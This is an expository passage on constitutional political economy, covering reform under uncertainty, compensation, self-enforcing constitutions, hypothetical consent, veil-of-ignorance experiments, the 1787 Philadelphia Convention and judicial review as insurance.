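Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, shows that the bias is less general than Fernandez and Rodrik thought. Suppose a worker can earn an extra 4 in wages over two years by changing jobs. She pays 2 for training and then learns that the change will cost her another 3. She would have opposed the reform if she had known the full cost of 5. But with the training already paid for, she changes jobs, and at the next vote she supports the reform because it now protects her higher wage.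 A reform can therefore last because people have adapted to it, even if they would have rejected it with full information.

Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why opening a country to foreign trade is so contentious. In Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments imposed trade reforms that business opposed and later defended. This fits their theory, but it could also have happened because businesses underestimated the benefits. The blog post *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform* criticizes Rodrik for refusing on principle to consider that voters make such mistakes.

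### Uneven knowledge

Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone is about equally uncertain, but in the 100-voter example, 49 people are certain and 51 are not. Ciccone points out that if all voters know only how many people will gain and lose, they will pass exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses. If all 100 voters in the example were equally uncertain, each would expect to gain 2.06 zlotys, and the reform would pass unanimously.

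The next table varies the number of gainers who know in advance that they will gain.

| Gainers who know they will gain | Other voters | What each of the others expects | Under majority rule | Under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +2.06 | Passes, 100 to 0 | Passes |
| 41 | 59 | +0.02 | Passes, 100 to 0 | Passes |
| 42 | 58 | −0.07 | Fails, 42 to 58 | Fails |
| 49 | 51 | −0.76 | Fails, 49 to 51 | Fails |
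| 51 | 49 | −1.00 | Passes, 51 to 49 | Fails |

The sure winners do the damage without voting against anything. Each one who learns that he will gain leaves worse odds for everybody else.

Under majority rule, the reform passes if people know nothing or everything about their own positions, and fails at some points in between. Under unanimity, more knowledge only makes it harder to pass. If people have accurate beliefs about the odds, uncertainty can never defeat a reform that fully informed voters would have passed unanimously. Nobody stands to lose from such a reform, so nobody has a reason to vote no, however unsure they are of the size of their gain. Fernandez and Rodrik's result therefore depends on a voting rule that lets some people override others. It is consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's claim about unanimous agreement, but refutes the looser idea that any increase in uncertainty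 makes a good change easier to pass.

Risk aversion helped the coastal and inland voters agree because the income pool removed a risk, but it can block a reform, which usually adds one. Suppose everyone now earns 65, and a reform would give each person an even chance of earning 100 or 36. Average income would rise to 68, but voters whose utility is the square root of income value that gamble the same as a certain income of 64, so they all vote no. If the reform came with a pool that paid everyone 68, they would all vote yes.

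### Paying the losers

In Rodrik's example, the winners could easily compensate the other voters. The 49 sure winners would gain 245 zlotys in total, while the 51 uncertain voters together expect to lose only 39. If the winners paid each uncertain voter 1 zloty in advance, each of those voters would expect to gain 0.24 zlotys overall, and each winner would still keep almost 4. Buchanan and Tullock recommend trades of this kind in their chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, because majority rule gives a passionate opponent no more weight than a supporter who hardly cares.

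A promise to compensate the losers later is much less useful. Once the reform is in force, the 51 people who gained from it have enough votes to keep it and cancel the compensation. The uncertain voters can foresee this, so the promise doesn't change their votes. The group could require 52 votes to cancel the compensation, which would leave the gainers one vote short, but that works only if the gainers respect the requirement when it costs them money.

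Paying people in advance is also difficult, because whoever designs the payments may not know how much each person stands to lose. Rodrik describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland in which a government wants workers to leave state firms and needs their unanimous consent. Suppose three workers would lose 1, 2 and 6. Only the workers know these figures, and each can claim to be the one who would lose 6, so the government has to pay each of them 6, a total of 18, to cover losses of 9. If raising taxes is costly enough, the government does better to go slowly, first offering a small payment that only the most employable worker accepts.

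### Once people know their positions

Suppose the coastal and inland groups set up their pool when the odds are even, and the coast turns out to be rich. Each coastal person then gives up 32 out of an income of 100. The pool was insurance, which is worth nothing to someone who knows he has escaped the loss. The inland group can't persuade the coast to stay by offering better terms, because any transfer leaves the coast worse off than no transfer.

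If the two groups also gain from cooperating in other ways, the coast may demand new terms instead of leaving. Suppose 12 of each person's income comes from trade between the regions and would be lost if the coast left. The coast would have 88 on its own, so it can credibly refuse to transfer more than 12. The inland group would have only 24 on its own, so it has to accept. Incomes are then 88 on the coast and 48 inland, instead of the 68 each that everyone voted for.

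People who foresee this can set the transfer at 12 from the start. At even odds, this smaller pool has an expected utility of 8.15, compared with 8.25 for the full pool and 8 for no pool, so it provides more than 60% of the full pool's benefit. It also gives the coast no reason to leave. People may therefore do better to choose a modest rule they will keep, even though everyone would prefer a more generous one if it were sure to last.

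### What could hold the agreement together

Courts work well for enforcing the agreement against a single coastal taxpayer who refuses to pay, because he is weak compared with everyone else. But the political theorist Russell Hardin points out in *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014) that while the state can usually enforce a contract, a constitution has no outside enforcer. A judgment against the whole coast has an effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on it, and many of them may live on the coast.

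Repeated dealings can replace an enforcer if people expect to need the agreement again. Suppose chance decides every year which group is rich, and the pool ends for good if the rich group refuses to pay. The rich group gains 1.75 units of utility this year by refusing and loses about 0.25 in each later year, so it will keep paying if it values each year at least 88% as much as the one before. If chance decides only once a decade, the figure rises to almost 99%. If the coast becomes rich permanently, it has no later need for the pool and will refuse to pay, however patient it is.

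Repeated dealings help sustain an agreement between two hunters who share their catch every evening. They help little when a single event settles everyone's position for good, even if people were completely uncertain beforehand.

Hardin's own explanation is that constitutions last because they are hard to replace. He calls establishing one a "massive act of coordination". Once it has been stable for a while, people expect one another to follow it, and anyone who goes against it ends up worse off even if nobody sets out to punish him. Someone who thinks his country should drive on the other side of the road still keeps to the usual side. For most people, accepting the existing rules is easier than trying to organize change. Hardin follows David Hume in calling this acquiescence rather than consent. The article *Constitutional stability* uses his idea to explain how constitutions become self-enforcing,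 meaning that people have reason to follow them without an outside enforcer.

This support is strongest when the people who would gain from a change are scattered. A baker who turns out to be a lifelong contributor to the shock fund would have to find thousands of others in the same position, agree with them on a replacement and persuade each of them that the rest will act. The coast can coordinate much more easily if it already has its own parliament, tax office and police, because its people know whom to follow if they break away. The difficulty of coordinating therefore protects a rule least against organized regions, parties or armies, which are also the groups most able to break it.

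The same deterrent would protect a constitution that a conqueror imposed. It explains why people keep to rules but not why the rules deserve to last, so it supports a rule that everyone chose behind a veil of uncertainty no more than it supports any other established rule.

### Promises that people made, and promises they would have made

If people on the coast voted for the pool and now refuse to pay, they are breaking a promise. Brennan and Buchanan base their account of justice on this idea in the chapter *Rules and Justice*. They argue that a person acts unjustly when he breaks rules he voluntarily accepted, even if he accepts the punishment. An American footballer who punches an opponent has wronged him even if his team takes the fifteen-yard penalty. A promise made under extreme duress may not be binding, but merely having had a weak bargaining position does not release someone from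 a promise.

What the coast promised also matters. Brennan and Buchanan imagine an umpire who announces in the final set of a tennis match that the net will be a foot higher. He treats the players unjustly if he made up the change himself, but not if the sport's governing body adopted it by procedures the players had accepted. Similarly, the coast breaks no promise if it repeals the pool by an amendment procedure both groups agreed to. The inland group loses just as much money either way, so a drafter who wants the promise to protect that group has to make repeal difficult from the start.

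Harsanyi and Rawls appeal to a choice that nobody made. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, objects that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he knew its value, a court cannot make him sell it at that price on Wednesday, after he learns it is worth far more. Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what he knows when he chooses, from his actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. A bet at good odds is in a person's antecedent interest even if the horse loses. The pool was in the coast's antecedent interest before anyone knew which region would be rich, but that alone does not make it fair to impose the pool on the coast afterwards if its people never agreed to it.

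Dworkin allows an exception for an unconscious patient who would agree to a blood transfusion if he were awake. The doctor acts on what the patient wants at the time. This reasoning doesn't apply to a coastal voter who knows that she is rich and opposes the pool, because she has no such present wish.

One reply is that imagined consent is useful because it draws attention to reasons. Dworkin describes a poker game in which the players discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One player refuses to abandon the hand because he is about to win. The fact that he would have agreed beforehand to abandon it does not bind him, but it suggests that he objects only because of his own cards. Rawls similarly defends the original position by saying that its conditions are ones that "we do in fact accept". If people agree that nobody should design a society's rules to suit his own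 class or talents, a choice made without knowledge of either shows them what that belief implies.

After this reply, the dispute is about whether those conditions are right. Dworkin argues that if it is plainly unfair for talented people to choose rules that reward their talents, that unfairness counts against the rules without any imagined contract. If it is not plainly unfair, making people ignorant of their talents changes what is in their interest, and their choice is then little evidence of what they owe one another. He still finds the original position persuasive, and treats it as a step in a deeper theory whose principles need their own defence. The imagined choice can still expose an objection that rests only on self-interest, as it does in the poker game. It is much less effective against a coastal voter who sincerely believes people are entitled to what they earn.

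Buchanan can reply differently, because people behind his veil of uncertainty can actually consent. He and Brennan share Dworkin's doubt, writing that it is unclear how anyone can be bound by promises he has not made. But if the two regions vote for the pool before they know which will be rich, the coast has made a promise. If it later objects, it is more like a man who sold the painting on Monday and wants it back on Wednesday than like the owner, who never sold it.

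But few people have ever voted on the basic rules they live under, and Brennan and Buchanan themselves sometimes rely on an imagined choice. They argue that agreement becomes more fully voluntary as the rules being chosen become more abstract, because at the extreme people know nothing about their own future positions and have no reason to coerce anyone. Real voters always know something about their future positions, even when they choose a procedure for amending the constitution.

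### People born later

Children born on the coast after the vote made no promise, and their parents could not make one for them. The children may also grow up knowing that the coast is rich, and so never face the uncertainty that made the pool attractive.

Brennan and Buchanan try to extend consent to such people through participation. Someone who asks to join a poker game tacitly accepts its rules, and a free immigrant arguably does the same. They admit that this is less clear for people born in a country, who may be playing "the only game in town" because they have nowhere else to go. They also appeal to expectations. People plan their lives around a rule that others have long followed, so someone who suddenly breaks it harms people who did not deserve it. That is a good reason to phase the pool out slowly. But it does not depend on consent, since in Brennan and Buchanan's example an outsider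 imposed the rules on everyone else. The same reason would apply equally to a pension scheme imposed by a dictator.

The reasons an imagined choice reveals for a rule apply to later generations as much as to the founders. If it is unfair for a region to keep all the benefits of good luck, it is still unfair a century after the vote. But the founders' unanimity adds nothing to these reasons, and a later citizen who rejects them never promised to follow the rule.

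A society could instead ask each generation to vote on the rules again. Those votes would be real, but many of the voters would already know their positions in society. Delaying the start of each new rule by twenty years would restore some of the uncertainty, as it did for the half-rich, half-poor population whose members change places over time. But if the voting age is 18, nobody under 38 when the rule takes effect will have voted on it.

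## Laboratory evidence on choice behind a veil

Experimenters can put people behind a veil by having them choose a rule and then assigning their positions under it by lot. The results are relevant to two claims, that a veil changes what people choose and that it makes them agree more. Buchanan and Tullock made the second claim. Testing it requires a control group of people who choose among the same options already knowing their positions, and the best-known experiments lack one.

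### Groups that had to agree

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether people in something like Rawls's original position would agree unanimously and whether they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report the full series of 98 sessions with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland.

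The students first read about four principles for distributing income:

1. Make the lowest income as high as possible, which is the difference principle applied to income.
2. Make the average as high as possible.
3. Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a certain floor.
4. Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest.

Anyone who chose the third or fourth principle had to name a dollar figure. In most versions, the students then made four choices on their own. After each choice, the student drew a slip that assigned an income class and showed what he or she would have received under every other principle. Students were paid $1 for each $10,000 of income.

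The five then discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. They could also propose their own principles. If they agreed, the experimenters drew an income distribution that fitted their principle and assigned the five incomes at random. If they didn't, the experimenters drew from all the distributions. The students hadn't seen these distributions in advance.

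An example from the students' booklet shows how the principles differ. Incomes are in thousands of dollars, and the averages are calculated as if each income were equally likely.

| Distribution | Incomes | Average | Principles that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 27, 24, 13, 12 | 21.6 | Highest average, or a floor of 12 |
| 2 | 28, 22, 20, 17, 13 | 20.0 | A gap of at most 15 |
| 3 | 31, 24, 21, 16, 14 | 21.2 | A floor of 14, or a gap of at most 17 |
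| 4 | 21, 20, 19, 16, 15 | 18.2 | Highest lowest income, or a floor of 15 |

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. All seven failures were among the 19 groups in Poland, where the organisers mistakenly called for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. In North America, where discussion continued as long as any member wanted, every group agreed. The Polish groups were behind the same veil, which suggests that time to talk matters a good deal, although the countries also differed in other ways.

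Eighty-one groups chose a principle, including a few that decided by majority vote. About 78% chose a guaranteed floor, ten groups chose the highest average, and one chose the difference principle. One student liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty" and you can still earn more by working harder.

These results clearly count against the prediction that people would choose the difference principle. They count less against Harsanyi than they seem to, because he expected people to maximize average utility, not average income. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. A chooser with the square-root utility from the pooling example is almost indifferent between the two, and someone a little more risk averse prefers distribution 3. Moving on to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by only another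 $1,000 and lowers the average by another $3,000, so only a very cautious person would choose it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer cite a model by Roger Howe and John Roemer in which moderately risk-averse people choose an income floor.

The floor was also the easiest option to agree on because a group could adjust the number. In the example, a floor of 12 gives the same result as the highest average, and a floor of 15 the same result as the difference principle. Groups chose quite different floors, averaging about $10,300 in Manitoba and $19,700 in Poland.

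Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the stakes, the wording and the voting rule, but they never ran a group that knew its incomes in advance. Their experiments therefore show that people can agree behind a veil, but not whether the veil causes the agreement.

### Does a veil change what people choose?

Other experiments include people who know their positions. In *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance*, Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2013) also varied the thickness of the veil. They put 170 participants in Hamburg into groups of ten for 32 rounds. In each round, everyone received 10 tokens to invest and had an equal chance of multiplying the investment by 1.2, 3 or 5.

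Before investing, each person chose one of three communities. Members of the first kept their own income, members of the second shared the total equally, and members of the third shared it in proportion to what each had invested. The third rule pooled the risk from the random multiplier but still rewarded investment. The table gives the average share of choices for each community.

| What participants knew when choosing | Keep own income | Share in proportion to investment | Share equally |
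|---|---|---|---|
| Their own multiplier | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Two equally likely multipliers | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Only the general odds | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Uncertainty therefore led more people to choose sharing. The thickness of the veil mattered less than the researchers had predicted, since the number of people who ended up sharing income did not differ significantly between the last two conditions. The published version of the study, *The role of ignorance in the emergence of redistribution* (Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt, 2019), also reports more redistribution under uncertainty than under full information.

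*In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Bjerk 2016) reports an experiment in which 86 students in Los Angeles earned money by answering quiz questions. Each student proposed what share of everyone's earnings the group should pool and divide equally. Bjerk then carried out one proposal chosen at random, so nobody had a reason to misstate what they wanted. Students who already knew their earnings proposed pooling 50% on average, compared with 40% among those who chose before learning the quiz topic or their earnings.

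Whether a veil increases redistribution depends on who would choose without one. If only the rich would choose, a veil makes them consider that they might be poor. But when Bjerk's students knew their earnings, the poor were choosing as well as the rich, and many of the poor wanted to pool everything. A veil removes their reason to demand that much, because they no longer know that they are poor.

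### Insurance or fairness?

A person who chooses to share behind a veil may want insurance or may think sharing is fair. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated these motives in an experiment with 167 students in Mannheim. The students divided 12 units of money between two roles. The first role started with all 12, and any unit moved to the second role lost half its value. Moving 4 units would leave 8 and 2, and moving 8 would give both roles 4.

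In one condition, people who knew they had the first role moved 1.6 units on average. In another, people chose before a random draw assigned one role to them and the other to a partner, and they moved 3.5 units. In the third, people faced the same draw alone, and nobody received the money for the other role. They had no partner to treat fairly, but they still moved 3.1 units.

Most of the increase therefore looks like insurance. A solitary chooser with the square-root utility of the pooling example would move 4 units, so the students' caution was not extraordinary. Men moved almost the same amount with a partner (2.8 units) as without (2.7). Women moved 5.0 units with a partner and 3.7 without, a statistically significant difference that suggests they also cared about equality. But only 40 women took part in the condition with a partner behind the veil, so the contrast between the sexes needs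 more evidence. The abstract of the published version, *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010), claims more broadly that many participants chose more equal divisions both for insurance and out of an impartial concern for equality.

Buchanan and Tullock need only the insurance motive, since they assume that people are self-interested. The fairness motive matters more for Rawls. A person who values equality for its own sake can choose equal shares without being extremely risk averse. About 14% of Hörisch's participants chose equal shares behind the veil, compared with 4% of the solitary choosers. In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues also compared choices with and without a veil, and similarly found that people behind it were less risk averse than Rawls's theory would suggest.

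Support for the difference principle varies widely with the design of the experiment. Hörisch notes that none of the groups in the 1987 paper chose it, but between 65% and 83% of people did in a 1993 study where the decisions were unpaid and participation was compulsory. She also describes a 1979 experiment in which people divided $3 between a high scorer and a low scorer in a test of motor skill. When they knew which scorer they were, 13% chose in line with maximin, compared with 52% when they didn't.

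### Does it make them agree more?

Hörisch's experiment cannot show how much people disagree when they know their roles, because only those in the richer role made a choice in that condition. Bjerk's experiment can show this, at least for what people want before they negotiate. Almost 70% of students who knew their earnings proposed pooling either nothing or everything. Over 70% of those with above-average earnings wanted to pool nothing, and almost 60% of those with below-average earnings wanted to pool everything.

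Behind the veil, fewer than 15% of students proposed pooling nothing and fewer than 10% proposed pooling everything. Most proposed pooling less than half, and those who later turned out to be rich had made much the same proposals as those who turned out to be poor. This is the clearest support here for Buchanan and Tullock, because the veil removed the conflict between people in different positions. But proposals ranged from 0% to 100%, and nobody had to accept anyone else's.

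In the Hamburg experiment, people's choices were less alike when they didn't know their own multipliers. Two participants picked at random would have chosen the same community about 52% of the time if they knew their multipliers, but only about 39% of the time if they knew just the general odds. Gerber and colleagues point out that different rules coexisted in every condition, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock's work would suggest.

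This is weaker evidence against Buchanan and Tullock than it seems, because the participants did not need a common rule. Among people who knew their multiplier was 5, 97% kept their own income, compared with 22% of those who knew it was 1.2. People with the low multiplier who joined a sharing community found few rich people there. The majority for keeping one's own income included almost everyone with a high multiplier, but it did not mean that people with a low multiplier accepted that rule.

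At the end, the researchers asked participants which rule they would impose on their whole group. This is closer to a constitutional choice, although the answers were hypothetical and unpaid. Of those who had known only the general odds, 67% wanted sharing in proportion to investment. In the condition with known multipliers, 61% of answers favoured keeping one's own income, but the share was 95% for a multiplier of 5 and 17% for a multiplier of 1.2. The veil made the largest bloc only slightly bigger, but it stopped people from dividing by position. The remaining third could still have blocked the proportional rule if unanimity had been required.

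Surprisingly many people refused to share when they knew only the general odds. If all ten members of a group had joined the proportional community and invested everything, each could have expected about 31 tokens. A person who kept her own income could expect the same amount, but would receive 12, 30 or 50 tokens depending on chance. In theory, risk-averse people should therefore all choose proportional sharing, yet 35% of choices were to keep one's own income.

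Gerber and colleagues trace part of this to people's expectations. Participants who had drawn a multiplier of 5 in the previous round were more likely to choose sharing than those who had drawn 1.2, as if they expected their luck to change, even though each draw was independent. Like the coastal and inland voters who each overestimated their prospects, they faced identical odds but acted as if the odds were different.

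A thin veil, which is closer to what real voters face, left people sharply divided. Those who knew that their multiplier was either 3 or 5 kept their own income 84% of the time, compared with 16% for those who knew it was either 1.2 or 3. The groups differed this much even though people in both could end up with a multiplier of 3.

Discussion can narrow disagreement even without a veil. In another condition, Bjerk let students who knew their earnings chat anonymously for five minutes before making proposals. The share who wanted to pool nothing fell from almost 35% to about 15%, and the share who wanted to pool half rose from about 5% to over 25%. Just over 30% still wanted to pool everything. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had both a veil and a long discussion, so some of their agreement may have come from the discussion.

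None of these experiments directly tests Buchanan and Tullock's claim. A direct test would require groups with known positions and groups with unknown positions to agree on one rule under the same procedure. Voigt's conclusion in his survey that experiments have refuted the main conjectures about veils is too strong for the claim about agreement, especially given Bjerk's results.

### How much the laboratory can show

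The stakes were small compared with a lifetime's income. In the booklet's first distribution, the difference between the highest and lowest incomes was worth $2. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered more in the group stage, and in one version they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it. Small stakes make agreement easier because people have little reason to hold out for a better rule, but they also reduce people's reason to want insurance.

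Most participants were students. Only 6% of Bjerk's participants called themselves conservative or extremely conservative, while 40% of Americans in a 2009 Gallup poll called themselves conservative or very conservative. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's Polish and North American students had different backgrounds and attitudes but chose similar principles, which is some reassurance. Bjerk also looked at American survey data. As people age, their earnings become less uncertain, and support for redistribution falls among the rich and rises among the poor. That fits his experiment, although much else changes with age.

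The design of *Choosing Justice* also encouraged unanimity. A group finished only when its members agreed, when they all accepted that agreement was impossible, or when time ran out. As in Rawls's original position, nobody could hold out for special terms. A group that failed to agree was assigned a distribution at random, so a group that cared about the result had some reason to agree and little to lose by agreeing.

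Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants chose from a short list of principles, as did participants in later experiments on principles for AI assistants. Frohlich and Oppenheimer let groups add principles, but a booklet had already taught them four and tested them on those. People who write a real constitution first have to decide what the options are, and they can disagree about that.

Finally, participants could not break the agreement once they knew their positions. In some versions of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, students chose a principle before they knew how they would earn money, then earned it by correcting spelling mistakes. According to Gerber and colleagues, letting students choose the principle significantly increased their productivity. But the experimenters deducted the tax on higher earners that funded the income floor, so students who turned out to be good spellers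 could not refuse to pay it.

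## Evidence from constitutions and treaties

Experimenters can randomly assign how much participants know about their own futures, but researchers studying constitutions have to look for drafters who happened to know more or less about theirs. If Buchanan and Tullock are right, drafters who are unsure of their future positions should agree more easily on general rules than on particular ones, and should give more protection to whoever ends up losing. Drafters who can foresee their positions should vote for their own interests.

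A clause that protects losers can have causes other than uncertainty. Suppose the coastal and inland regions write a constitution that sets up an independent court. Each may be unsure who will govern, as the theory requires. Alternatively, the inland region may have demanded the court as a condition for joining (bargaining power), both regions may believe in the rule of law even when it works against them (ideology), or their lawyers may have copied a neighbour's constitution (imitation). The wording could be the same in every case, so researchers need evidence of what the drafters knew as well as what they wrote.

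### The Philadelphia Convention

In the summer of 1787, delegates from twelve of the thirteen American states met in Philadelphia and wrote the US Constitution. It replaced the Articles of Confederation, which had left most power with the states.

Some delegates argued much as Buchanan and Tullock later did. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, quotes George Mason, who warned the rich that within a few years their descendants would be scattered among the lowest classes. Mason argued that concern for their families should therefore be enough to make them care about the rights of the poor. Gouverneur Morris applied the same reasoning to the states, arguing that nobody could say whether he or his children would still live in the same state a year later.

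Vermeule finds that these arguments largely failed. In many cases delegates from large and small states pursued short-term interests, and they settled the major choices partly by frank bargaining. He points out that people care less about distant years and know less about them. Suppose a delegate expects a rule to gain his state 10 a year for twenty years, and thinks a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 are equally likely in each year after that. His expected gain from those later years is zero, so he supports the rule however long it lasts. The later years would count against the rule only if he were averse to risk on behalf of people not yet born.

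The historian Charles Beard claimed in 1913 that nearly all the delegates stood to profit from the constitution they wrote. Economists have tested this with regressions, which estimate how strongly one characteristic of a delegate, such as owning slaves, is associated with voting yes when the other characteristics are held constant. In *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (1986), McGuire and Ohsfeldt found that delegates who owned slaves or represented slaveowners were more likely to oppose a national form of government. According to Vermeule, McGuire's 1988 study linked votes to the economic interests of constituents and, less strongly, to the delegates' own. Later work that excluded absent delegates and returned to the original records found a stronger link to the delegates' own interests and a weaker one to those of their constituents.

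One reason for the disagreement is that the convention recorded only how each state voted, so researchers have to use speeches and motions to infer what individual delegates wanted. The fullest data set, which Dougherty and Heckelman (2016) describe in *Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls*, has 5,121 positions for 55 delegates on 620 motions. That is 15% of the possible total, although many of the missing positions are for delegates who were absent. Positions are also easier to infer for delegates who spoke often.

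Heckelman and Dougherty (2013), in *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, used more than 600 of the convention's votes to place each delegate on a single scale, which mainly measures how nationalist he was. Blackman (2011), in *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, quotes the summary of what appears to be an earlier version of this work. A delegate's position on the scale was associated with his kind of political experience, whether he owned slaves or private bank securities, and how fully his state had paid the money the old Congress requested.

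### Broad design and particular rules

A correlation between owning slaves and voting against national power suggests that delegates could foresee some effects of the new constitution, but it doesn't show whether they would have agreed more easily if they had foreseen less. Comparing different questions at the same convention is more useful, because some were much easier to connect with a delegate's interests than others.

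Jillson and Eubanks (1984), in *The Political Structure of Constitution Making*, start from Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between choosing how to organize a government and choosing its decision rules. They argue that delegates divided by principle over general questions, such as whether to have a strong national government, but by state size and region over particular rules, such as how many seats each state would have.

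Their evidence for the first two weeks is a factor analysis of 36 votes, which identifies groups of states that tended to vote alike and scores each state on how closely its votes followed each group. Two groups account for 64% of the variation in votes. Pennsylvania (0.82), Maryland (0.77), New York (0.76), Delaware (0.70) and Virginia (0.66) wanted a national government over a large republic. South Carolina (0.86), Georgia (0.81) and Connecticut (0.63) preferred gradual changes that kept more power in the states. Massachusetts and North Carolina divided their support between the two groups.

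State size does not explain this split, since Virginia had more than ten times as many people as Delaware. Slavery does not fully explain it either, because Virginia and Maryland were on the opposite side from South Carolina and Georgia. But the regional pattern could reflect interests that Jillson and Eubanks do not count, and McGuire and Ohsfeldt found that slaveowners voted differently on this kind of question.

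Other work supports a weaker version of the distinction. According to an Independent Institute review of McGuire's 2003 book, delegates' personal interests mattered more for specific provisions than for the overall design. In *Voting for a founding*, Pope and Treier (2015) divided votes from the convention's first two months into those on representation, national institutions and federalism. They concluded that economic interests had a powerful influence, but that any one interest mattered only on some of these subjects.

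This supports Buchanan and Tullock's account of interests more than their prediction of agreement. Delegates seem to have relied less on their interests when the effects of a choice were hard to trace, yet they still formed two stable, opposed groups. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, they disagreed about constitutional theories. Some believed only small republics could stay free, while James Madison believed a large one would be more stable because it contained so many different interests.

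The Great Compromise, the convention's most famous agreement, was a deal between people who knew their positions. It gave the states equal votes in the Senate and seats in the House of Representatives according to population. Dougherty (2024) writes that tempers then cooled, and the delegates began to draft a much more powerful central government than the one under the Articles. One claim he lists from the literature is that the compromise itself increased support for such a government. If so, the small states, which had expected to lose under a stronger national government, accepted it because their Senate seats made them more certain of their place in it.

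Bargaining power does not explain everything either. In *The Power of the Lower South*, Dougherty and Bakker (2014) argue that delegates from the Lower South succeeded more often when their interests were close to the mainstream, contrary to the common belief that they got their way by holding extreme positions. One would expect this pattern under majority voting, and the convention decided by a majority of states. Its constitution needed the approval of only nine states to take effect. The convention is therefore a poor test of unanimous agreement even among those present, and enslaved people had no say at all. They were on the losing side of a permanent division, and Buchanan and Tullock said their analysis had little relevance to divisions of that kind.

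### Inferring uncertainty from a text

*Behind a Veil of Ignorance?*, the 2015 collection that contains Voigt's survey, also includes an attempt to use constitutions to measure how uncertain their drafters were. The method counts every statement that grants or denies somebody a power, and records whether the power rests on authority, wealth or knowledge. The U.S. Constitution's statement that Congress may declare war would count as authority.

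Inferring drafters' uncertainty from the text they wrote requires assuming that politicians are more likely to lose office than their money or expertise. Uncertain drafters should therefore find it easiest to agree on rules about political authority, and will leave more divisive matters to ordinary legislation. On this reasoning, a text that deals mostly with authority comes from drafters behind a thick veil of uncertainty.

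In sixteen national constitutions, an average of 75% of the powers rested on authority, from 62% in Switzerland to 85% in the United States. A related measure, which counts powers that rest on authority and act on other people, tended to be higher in more democratic countries. This fits the idea that democratic politicians are less sure of staying in office.

These figures cannot be used to test Buchanan and Tullock's theory, because the method assumes the theory is true when it infers uncertainty from the text. A constitution might also discuss authority because its main purpose is to set up offices, whatever the drafters know about their futures. The United States is a particular problem for the method, since it gets the highest score for authority even though the voting studies show many of its drafters following interests they could already see. A better measure would use evidence from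 outside the text, such as how close the last election was.

### Courts as insurance

Governing parties have a reason to dislike independent courts, which can overrule them, so the existence of these courts needs explaining. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that parties create them as insurance, because a party that may lose the next election wants a court that can protect it from the winner.

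Suppose governing without a court is worth 10 to a party and being in opposition is worth 0. A court prevents the worst abuses, which lowers the value of governing to 7 and raises the value of opposition to 5. A party with a probability *p* of winning prefers to have the court if 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 10*p*, which means *p* must be below 62.5%. Two parties will both agree to the court if each has between a 37.5% and a 62.5% chance of winning, but a dominant party with a higher chance will refuse.

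Ginsburg's comparison of Taiwan and South Korea fits this pattern. One party dominated Taiwan for decades, and its constitutional court was weak until politics became more competitive. South Korea adopted a new constitution in 1987, when several parties had a realistic chance of power, and created a constitutional court that became influential. But the two countries differ in many other ways.

Judicial independence requires the party that wins an election to keep obeying the courts. Matthew Stephenson (2003) models this as a repeated game in which each party restrains itself in office so that its rivals will do the same later. In his model, independence lasts if elections are competitive, the parties are patient and risk-averse, and the judges are moderate enough that every party can tolerate their rulings.

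In the example, a governing party gains 3 this year by ignoring the court. If that permanently ends the court's independence, and elections are annual with each party equally likely to win, the party loses an average of 1 in every later year. It will obey if it values each year at least 75% as much as the one before. A party with a 60% chance of winning each election loses an average of only 0.2 in every later year, so it will obey only if it values each year at least about 94% as much as the one before. A small electoral advantage can therefore make an independent court much harder to sustain, even if both parties would have voted to create it.

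In 2014, Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested several explanations for why countries adopt constitutional review, which lets judges strike down laws. Using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011, they found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics influenced adoption. They found no general evidence that countries were following international norms, so this test supports insurance more than imitation. But adopting review on paper does not guarantee that governments will respect it.

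Maria Popova's work on Russia and Ukraine is evidence against the insurance theory. She compared court cases over who could stand for parliament in Ukraine in 2002 and Russia in 2003. A candidate's political affiliation affected rulings more in Ukraine, although its elections were more competitive. A government that fears losing has more to gain from a friendly judge before the vote. The insurance theory treats a party's chance of winning as fixed, but a party that controls the courts may be able to raise that chance.

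### Making decision-makers uncertain on purpose

Once a constitution is in force, legislators usually know who will gain from a law. Vermeule describes how constitutional rules can make them less sure. He contrasts this with the American constitution's main strategy, the separation of powers, which leaves people's self-interest unchanged and sets institutions against one another.

The American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws because a legislature that could punish past acts could single out its enemies. Legislators find it harder to predict who will break a law in future. Vermeule makes a similar case for settling the order of succession before a president dies, because members of Congress who waited until afterwards would know which candidates they were helping.

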